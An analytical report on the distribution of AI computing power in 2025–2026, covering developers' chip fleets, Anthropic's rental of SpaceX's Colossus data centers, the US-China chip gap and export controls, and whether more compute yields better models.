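Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates this mainly from electrical power and spending. OpenAI's chips are the easiest to estimate because it has disclosed the capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts those figures into numbers of chips using the power each type of chip and server needs and a guess at how many of each type OpenAI had. As a check, it divides the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible hourly prices, and gets a broadly similar answer. The estimate would be up to 30% lower if OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling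 and other overheads, and about 25% higher if Epoch AI counted the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

Epoch AI sets a range of plausible values for each uncertain input, such as the mix of chips. It then draws values from those ranges many times and calculates the fleet each time (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). The 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results.

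The evidence on Anthropic is less direct. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are cheap but need more electricity, and it may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic got the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s from Amazon's Indiana campus alone.

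It is hard to estimate what share of Google's and Meta's chips goes to their AI labs. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, but about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e. In mid-2025 it used perhaps half of its chips to pick posts and advertisements, and it has since given its AI lab a higher priority. The estimates for both labs are so uncertain that DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

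Ranking companies by the chips they own instead would put Google far ahead, and OpenAI and Anthropic would barely appear. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so it can show who could withdraw chips from a developer but not how many chips the developer can use.

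A developer also cannot use its whole fleet to build better models. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving its roughly one billion users and doing research and training. In 2024 a larger share had gone to research and training. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was the equivalent of about 870,000 H100 chips. Meta's lab had a smaller fleet, but it could have matched OpenAI's computing power for research and training by devoting nearly 90% of its chips to that work. A company's lead in total chips can therefore be much larger than its lead in chips available for research.

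These leads can also be measured in time, as capability lags are. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily through 2025, it reached the size of Anthropic's year-end fleet around the beginning of October, three months before Anthropic did. By the same method, SpaceXAI was about eight months behind OpenAI. These estimates are rough, but neither lag is longer than the usual one between leading models and those that follow them. The gaps in chips between leading companies look large mainly because fleets grow so fast.

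The best evidence for 2026 is spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole year. A quarterly rate is not quite comparable with an annual plan, but Anthropic has clearly moved well beyond 40% of OpenAI's spending. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have five to six gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. If they are right, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic will have disappeared within about a year, even though OpenAI nearly tripled its own capacity.

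### How Anthropic rented a competitor's data center

Much of Anthropic's growth in 2026 came from SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, Axios reported. Anthropic had been rationing its service, and subscribers used up their allowances faster during the busiest hours, 5 to 11 a.m. in California, according to Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*.

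Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal on May 6, three months after Musk had called the company "evil". At the same time, it doubled one of the main usage limits on its coding product and ended the peak-hour restriction for most individual subscribers. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e, which was a quarter of what Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025 and about half of what SpaceXAI had. If nothing else had changed since the end of 2025, the deal would have widened Anthropic's advantage over SpaceXAI from about twofold to nearly fivefold.

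The arrangement soon grew. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares what the two companies told the US securities regulator:

| | June 2026 (SpaceX) | October 2026 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44–46 billion, to May 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| Either side can first give 90 days' notice | After three months | January and March 2027, under separate agreements |

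The first version covered about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. In the third quarter, an unnamed customer paid SpaceX about $5 billion. Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. If so, SpaceX supplied about half of Anthropic's compute by value.

SpaceX may have had other reasons for the deal besides moving its own training to a newer site. Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had tried and failed to make Colossus 1 work well for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the problems in that report: data took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away, the network was aging, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. Alderson suspects that SpaceX also wanted the income before it sold shares to the public. These reasons may all be true. A site that is hard to join to others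 for one huge training run can still be good for answering customers, because that doesn't require the sites to work together.

SpaceX had a large fleet of chips and too little use for it, while Anthropic had too few chips for its popular model. Anthropic had the revenue to rent chips from SpaceX, but SpaceX could not use its chips to produce an equally popular model in the same few months. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to the two companies, and Musk has warned that this might be more profitable than developing new AI. One deal is limited evidence, especially since the site had technical problems, but it suggests that a company's lead in chips is fragile when a rival has a better-selling model, because somebody, perhaps even the leader, will usually rent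 chips to the rival.

Anthropic's gain may not last either. Either side can give notice on the first agreement in January 2027, so Anthropic could lose that capacity by early April. Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily rent the chips to someone else, given the shortage, or use them for its own models. If Grok improved enough to need the chips, SpaceX could give three months' notice and take back a large part of the computing power that Anthropic acquired in 2026.

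### What a company cannot buy quickly

Companies rarely find computing power equal to 300,000 H100 equivalents already running and available to rent. Anthropic normally arranges its computing power 12 to 18 months before it can use it. If the world's stock of AI computing power triples each year, it grows three- to fivefold in that time, so a company that only wants to keep its share has to arrange to have three to five times as much as it has now.

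An AI company must also order chips before it knows how much its customers will use. If it orders too few, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too many, it may not earn enough to pay for them. Amodei has said Anthropic plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of those obligations falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic owes some of the money even if the chips sit unused, but most of its customers have made no such commitment to Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook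 for billions in compute*.

Buying computing power at short notice costs more. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid well above the usual rate for Colossus 1. Anthropic's spending of about $5 billion on short-term computing power turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic was still able to pay, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from its example that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the leading developers from growing in the near future.

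The supply of buildings and power is harder to speed up. New data centers take years to build, and local grids often cannot supply them, so developers have begun to arrange their own power stations. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centers, though developers may never build some of it. Anthropic has signed some power and data center agreements that last 20 years, four times as long as its Broadcom leases, and it commits to buildings first and chooses the chips later. A lead in power and buildings may last longer than the chips themselves, because a developer that has secured both can install each new generation of chips, while a rival that starts later has to wait for the power and buildings.

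SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) identifies chip and memory supply as the emerging limits on its expansion. Other customers hold much of the existing cloud capacity under long contracts, so a developer that needs computing power quickly may have to persuade one of them to give up some of its share.

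Developers that rent chips also depend on companies that compete with them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and that Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders. In a severe shortage, Google would have an obvious reason to serve DeepMind first. But all three companies would also have reasons to keep supplying Anthropic, because they have invested in it and use its models, and their contracts presumably limit how abruptly they can withdraw.

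Anthropic is trying to depend less on its suppliers. It has spent years on software that moves its work among four families of chips, so it can use whatever a supplier has available. It has also begun leasing chips directly and putting them in data centers that partners run for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. These chips would be much harder for a competitor to take away, but Anthropic would still owe the rent if its customers left.

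These limits give a leader some protection. A company that has ordered more of next year's chips than its rivals can expect to stay ahead for about 12 to 18 months, unless a rival finds another cluster like Colossus 1. If the company stops ordering, its lead will start to shrink when the last of those chips arrive.

Leads may become harder to overturn later in the decade. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute, so a developer with enough money could grow by outbidding others for chips. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20%, roughly their actual share, and quadruple their fleets each year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. By then, neither could grow much faster than the world's stock without taking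 chips from the other. A company ahead at that point, with long contracts for power and chips, could probably hold its lead longer than any developer can now.

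## The chip gap between the United States and China

Anthropic closed much of its gap with OpenAI in 2026 by renting chips, some of them from a competitor. Chinese developers have fewer ways to do this because the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China is trying to make its own, but a few companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, control the hardest steps in the supply chain it depends on.

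One of those steps is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML has built machines that use it. US export controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies will have their own before 2030. Older machines can print fairly fine patterns by going over the same layer several times, but this is slower and costlier, and more can go wrong.

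Fabrication turns the printed silicon into working chips. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic, into each square millimetre. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million. Both companies are improving, but Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies (pieces of silicon) placed beside the processor. It holds the data the chip is working on and delivers it fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, is only beginning to make HBM in quantity, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind.

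An American company that falls behind can order from the same suppliers as its rivals. China has to build up all three industries itself, and a shortage in any one of them limits how much computing power it can produce.

### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Huawei designs most of the AI chips made in China. In a 2026 study of the company's plans, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia would each produce during the year:

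| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average power per chip | 0.59 H100e | 3.9 H100e | 6.6 times |
| Total | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 times |

The United States has better chips and more of them. These advantages multiply, and chip performance contributes more than chip count. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The total computing power of Huawei's chips is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

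Huawei could not make even these 1.5 million chips with Chinese HBM alone. Only about 240,000 of them use Chinese HBM. About 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that is easier to get. These slower chips suit the first stage of inference, when the model reads a prompt, but not the second, when it writes an answer and must repeatedly fetch its weights from memory.

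Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the United States restricted its sale. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. To see what would remain, it calculated how much Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
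| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The memory shortage eases because CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects it to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so most of the gain in memory doesn't narrow the gap. Huawei's output would reach about a million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's.

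Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, than on computing power, but it still reaches only 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Smuggling would narrow the computing power gap without closing it. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

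In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e that year, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. Huawei would have to double its output every year from 2026 to reach that level. But Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's output will also double each year to 2028, so Huawei would gain ground only if Nvidia slowed down.

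These forecasts could be wrong. Nvidia has not settled the design of its 2028 chip, and other Chinese companies such as Cambricon also make AI chips. The H100e count probably overstates Huawei's effective computing power, because its software is less mature and its chips spend more time idle. Still, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei would if it were limited to Chinese HBM.

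Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It infers the site's power from the cooling equipment and checks whether the fans are turning. Builders started clearing land in October 2023, and by August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI puts it at 7% of SpaceX's newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100e in early 2028, still less than half of Colossus 1.

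### How China gets foreign chips

If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, they would be much further behind than they are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source it can find, roughly to the end of 2025:

| Source | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
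| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about a seventh of all the AI computing power ever sold. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are so uncertain that it may be partly luck.

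Some of the chips in the "made by Chinese companies" row contain foreign parts. In 2024 Huawei got around US export controls by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Huawei used dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025. If TSMC made the dies for all 650,000 of the 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts, those chips account for about 500,000 H100e, more than half of the total counted as Chinese-made. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC.

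**Permitted sales.** Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just within US export rules. After the United States banned the A100 in 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The United States banned those a year later, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. These count as about 224,000 H100e because each does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. But the H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth.

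According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US government began in January 2026 to review applications to sell China chips such as the H200 case by case. It had previously presumed it would refuse them. The H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them would roughly double China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that a sale of that size would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because nobody had confirmed them.

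**Smuggling.** Traffickers buy chips in one country and resell them in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found direct evidence, in indictments and news reports, of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's lower figure combines its own simulation for 2025 with a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 from the think tank CNAS (2025). News of one plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, so another indictment could easily change it again.

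Trade records offer a more systematic check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips provided as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, they would amount to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range. The SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026, and outsiders can't easily check it because the firm sells the underlying data.

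A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to use it in another country. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies. Some Chinese companies may also have bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reports that American officials say such purchases have required a license since 2023.

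Chinese developers seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this, arguing that data takes too long to travel to and from China, but in a training run the chips mostly exchange data with each other, inside one data center. The White House also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on chips in Thailand.

### The rule on remote use

The United States moved against overseas rental on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main requirements:

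- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or Chinese parents. This applies worldwide.
- Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.
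- Data centers that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future chips.
- Chip factories must check certain customers more carefully, which makes it harder to repeat the Sophgo purchase.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

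12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

This is less than 1% of Horinger. The rule counts connected data centers together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips, but that is hardly enough to train a leading model.

Sellers of Nvidia chips responded quickly by refusing to supply smaller cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Supply was already tightening. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that racks of Nvidia B300 chips were selling for $2.8 million on the black market.

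The rule may matter a good deal to Chinese developers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model is about two months behind the leaders at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, Moonshot's average lag would rise from five months with a release every six months to eight months with a release every year. The increase would probably be larger in practice, because a developer with fewer chips would also struggle to be only two months behind at release.

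The cause of Zhipu AI's delay is less clear. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source told The Business Times that American companies' better defences against distillation had already delayed it. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Zhipu AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

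The rule has gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Exporters break the rule only if they know who will use the chips, and the government may grant licenses or soften the rule after the public comment period ends in January. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had resisted it to the end. The same government had loosened its policy on H200 sales ten months earlier. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A chip lead that depends on export controls can shrink quickly if the policy changes.

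### If China put its chips into one project

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project argues that a country's total number of chips matters less than how many go to a single project. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a fivefold lead. But the American chips are split among companies. If China gave two thirds of its chips to one national project, that project would have 10% of the world's total. The AI Futures Project expected the largest American project to have 15% to 20% by 2026 or 2027, only one and a half to two times as much.

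The estimate for China has been fairly accurate. Epoch AI counts about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 as having ended up there, and ChinaTalk's total is about 14% because it includes rented chips. The estimate for the leading American project was too high, at least at first. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which was 11% of the world's running chips. A Chinese national project with two thirds of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's total would have had 1.9 million, so it could have been slightly larger than OpenAI.

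American developers have grown a lot since then. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, that would be about 4.6 to 5.5 million H100e each, and probably more, because newer chips use power more efficiently. China's total might be 3.9 million H100e if it added only Chinese-made chips, or 4.9 million if it also smuggled, bought or rented another million. Two thirds of China's total would be 2.6 to 3.3 million.

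| | AI Futures Project's forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national project | 10% of world total | 1.9 million H100e | 2.6–3.3 million H100e |
| Largest American project | 15–20% of world total | 1.7 million H100e | 4.6–5.5 million H100e |
| American advantage | 1.5–2 times | 0.9 times | 1.4–2.1 times |

The forecast therefore looks about right for the end of 2026, provided China concentrates its chips. If the new rule also took away the million H100e that Chinese companies rented abroad, the American advantage would be 2.4 to 2.9 times in the lower case for China.

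The AI Futures Project assumed that China would start concentrating its chips in 2026 and nearly finish by 2027, but Chinese developers still run separate projects. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI each train their own models, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have their own projects in Southeast Asia. If these projects merged, the companies would have to give up chips they need for customers, as American companies would in a similar merger.

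Even a determined government would struggle to combine the chips, which include Huawei's Ascends, A100s from 2020, H20s built for inference and Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers. A training run works best on many identical chips with fast connections, so a national project would get less from 2.6 million H100e than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Running many copies of a finished model is easier to spread over different chips and sites. China could therefore narrow the gap more easily in inference than in training.

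The AI Futures Project also assumed that the United States would keep enforcing its controls poorly, and it expected a wider American lead if enforcement improved. The November rule is a step toward better enforcement. For now, the gap between actual American and Chinese projects is much wider than the gap with a hypothetical Chinese national project. Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, has less than 5% of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

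### Could China catch up in the 2030s?

The AI Futures Project believes that China will be in a strong position if the most important advances in AI come in the 2030s. China has plenty of electricity, while American developers already struggle to get enough. This advantage matters little while China is short of chips, but it would matter more once China could make enough of them. Plentiful electricity would also partly make up for the weakness of Chinese chips. Horinger gets about half as much computing power from each megawatt as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, which is less of a problem where power is cheap.

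Chinese companies are also finding ways around their lack of advanced lithography. Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that more transistors fit into the same area. It aims to reach a transistor density by 2031 that is far higher than SMIC can print in one layer. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining the layers, and Chinese companies have long experience in assembling chips. Besi, a Dutch company that sells some of these tools, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

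Huawei has started with phone chips, which are much easier to stack because they are small and run cool. Suppose 70% of phone-sized dies, with an area of 137 square millimetres, come out without a defect. At the same rate of defects, the share of good dies at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest possible size, is

0.7^(800/137) ≈ 12%.

A stack works only if both of its dies work. If Huawei paired dies without testing them first, only 1% to 2% of the stacks made from large dies would work (0.12 × 0.12), compared with about half of those made from dies the size of a phone chip. Huawei can raise these yields by using smaller dies and reducing defects, but it doesn't plan to stack its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia will probably stack its own in 2028, on a much more advanced process.

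Larger clusters could help sooner. Nvidia's fastest network usually joins 72 chips, while Huawei plans to ship a system in late 2026 that joins 8,192. Huawei's chips are slower, but many more of them can work closely together. But distant chips in such a large system have to share connections, which can get congested, so software must keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how well this works.

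Software has been a weak point for Huawei. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a run. Epoch AI has described Chinese chip software as buggy and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. But Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and that developers are beginning to train on them too. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is plausible.

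American controls may have contributed to this progress. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and they find faults that Huawei can fix in its software and its next designs. Nvidia improved its own products in much the same way, by working with the leading American developers. Hugging Face suggests that the shift to Chinese chips could eventually move the center of AI development from the United States to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for looser controls, which would let his company profit from more sales abroad. He says such sales by American companies would hold back their Chinese rivals.

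This argument is stronger for software than for production. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory and, increasingly, advanced manufacturing, rather than customers, and more orders from Chinese developers cannot fix either shortage quickly. Controls on finished chips give Huawei a protected market, and over a decade the income could pay for better factories and tools. But controls on memory and lithography machines hold back production for that market. Even if the United States lifted its controls, China would still have good reasons to build its own chip industry, since the United States could reimpose them.

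The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed weak, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if enforcement became strict and covered manufacturing equipment and components. It feared that with weak enforcement the American lead would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Epoch AI's forecast makes that look unlikely if China has to rely on its own factories, because even in the optimistic case Huawei's 2030 output would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output. Before 2030, China could catch up much faster by buying or renting American chips than by making its own.

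## Whether more chips lead to better models

Chinese developers have usually stayed less than a year behind the American leaders, despite having far fewer chips. Perhaps extra chips stop improving a model much once a developer has enough, in which case the gap in models should shrink. Or perhaps followers keep up mainly by copying, and the leader uses its extra chips to renew its lead after each round of copying. Followers would then stay some months behind for as long as the gap in chips lasted.

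### Bigger runs and more experiments

The most direct use of extra chips is a larger training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. A better model therefore doesn't always need a larger run.

Extra chips also pay for experiments, which use most of the computing power that developers devote to research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

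| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, for training data that other models wrote, and for models the companies never released.

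The Chinese figures for total spending come from documents the companies published before selling stock. OpenAI's are rougher, because Epoch AI relied on press reports and its own estimates of what each model cost. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. That gives a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. But chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

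MiniMax's whole R&D compute budget was less than a third of what OpenAI spent on final training runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. A company with that budget can test many ideas that a smaller rival has to guess about.

If followers saved much compute by waiting to see which ideas work, they would spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but its share drops to about 12% without its video models, and Zhipu AI's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether followers save much this way.

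### Methods that work best at scale

Some methods save more computation on large training runs than on small ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study that sorted methods by whether they help at every size. The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, and measured how much extra computation it would need to do equally well without each method. Three methods that help at every size (LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention) together reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5. The Transformer saves little computation in very small models but reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more in large ones. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed unimportant when its inventors tested it on small models in 2019, and became valuable only as models grew.

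Josephson guesses that methods of this kind account for about 99% of the computation that better algorithms have saved. But nearly all of that saving comes from the Transformer and its descendants, so the estimate is largely evidence about one invention. The study also tested only one small model and left out the trial-and-error training that developers now depend on.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, objects that researchers can use smaller tests to predict how a method will perform at full size. He notes that algorithms have kept improving at the same pace even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" test at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outsiders can get. That is an obstacle for a university, but less of one for Moonshot or DeepSeek. The new American rule on remote use still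 lets a Chinese company rent several hundred H100s.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of AI that improves AI, cites better evidence from a study by MIT researchers. The study found that new algorithms made small pre-training runs about 1.5 times as efficient each year and the largest runs about 2.5 times as efficient. Over five years, those gains compound to a factor of about 8 for small runs and 98 for the largest.

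Developers may have found methods that suit large runs partly because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a laboratory that expects more chips every year has little reason to improve small runs, unlike one that can't get more. The difference between 1.5 and 2.5 might therefore shrink if developers with few chips did more of the research.

### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap by itself

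Training gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that labeled 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, correctly. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out what such savings do to a leader's advantage. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware turns the dollars into arithmetic operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

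performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, with two results:

- **The access effect:** reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys higher performance, so developers that were already ahead can go further.

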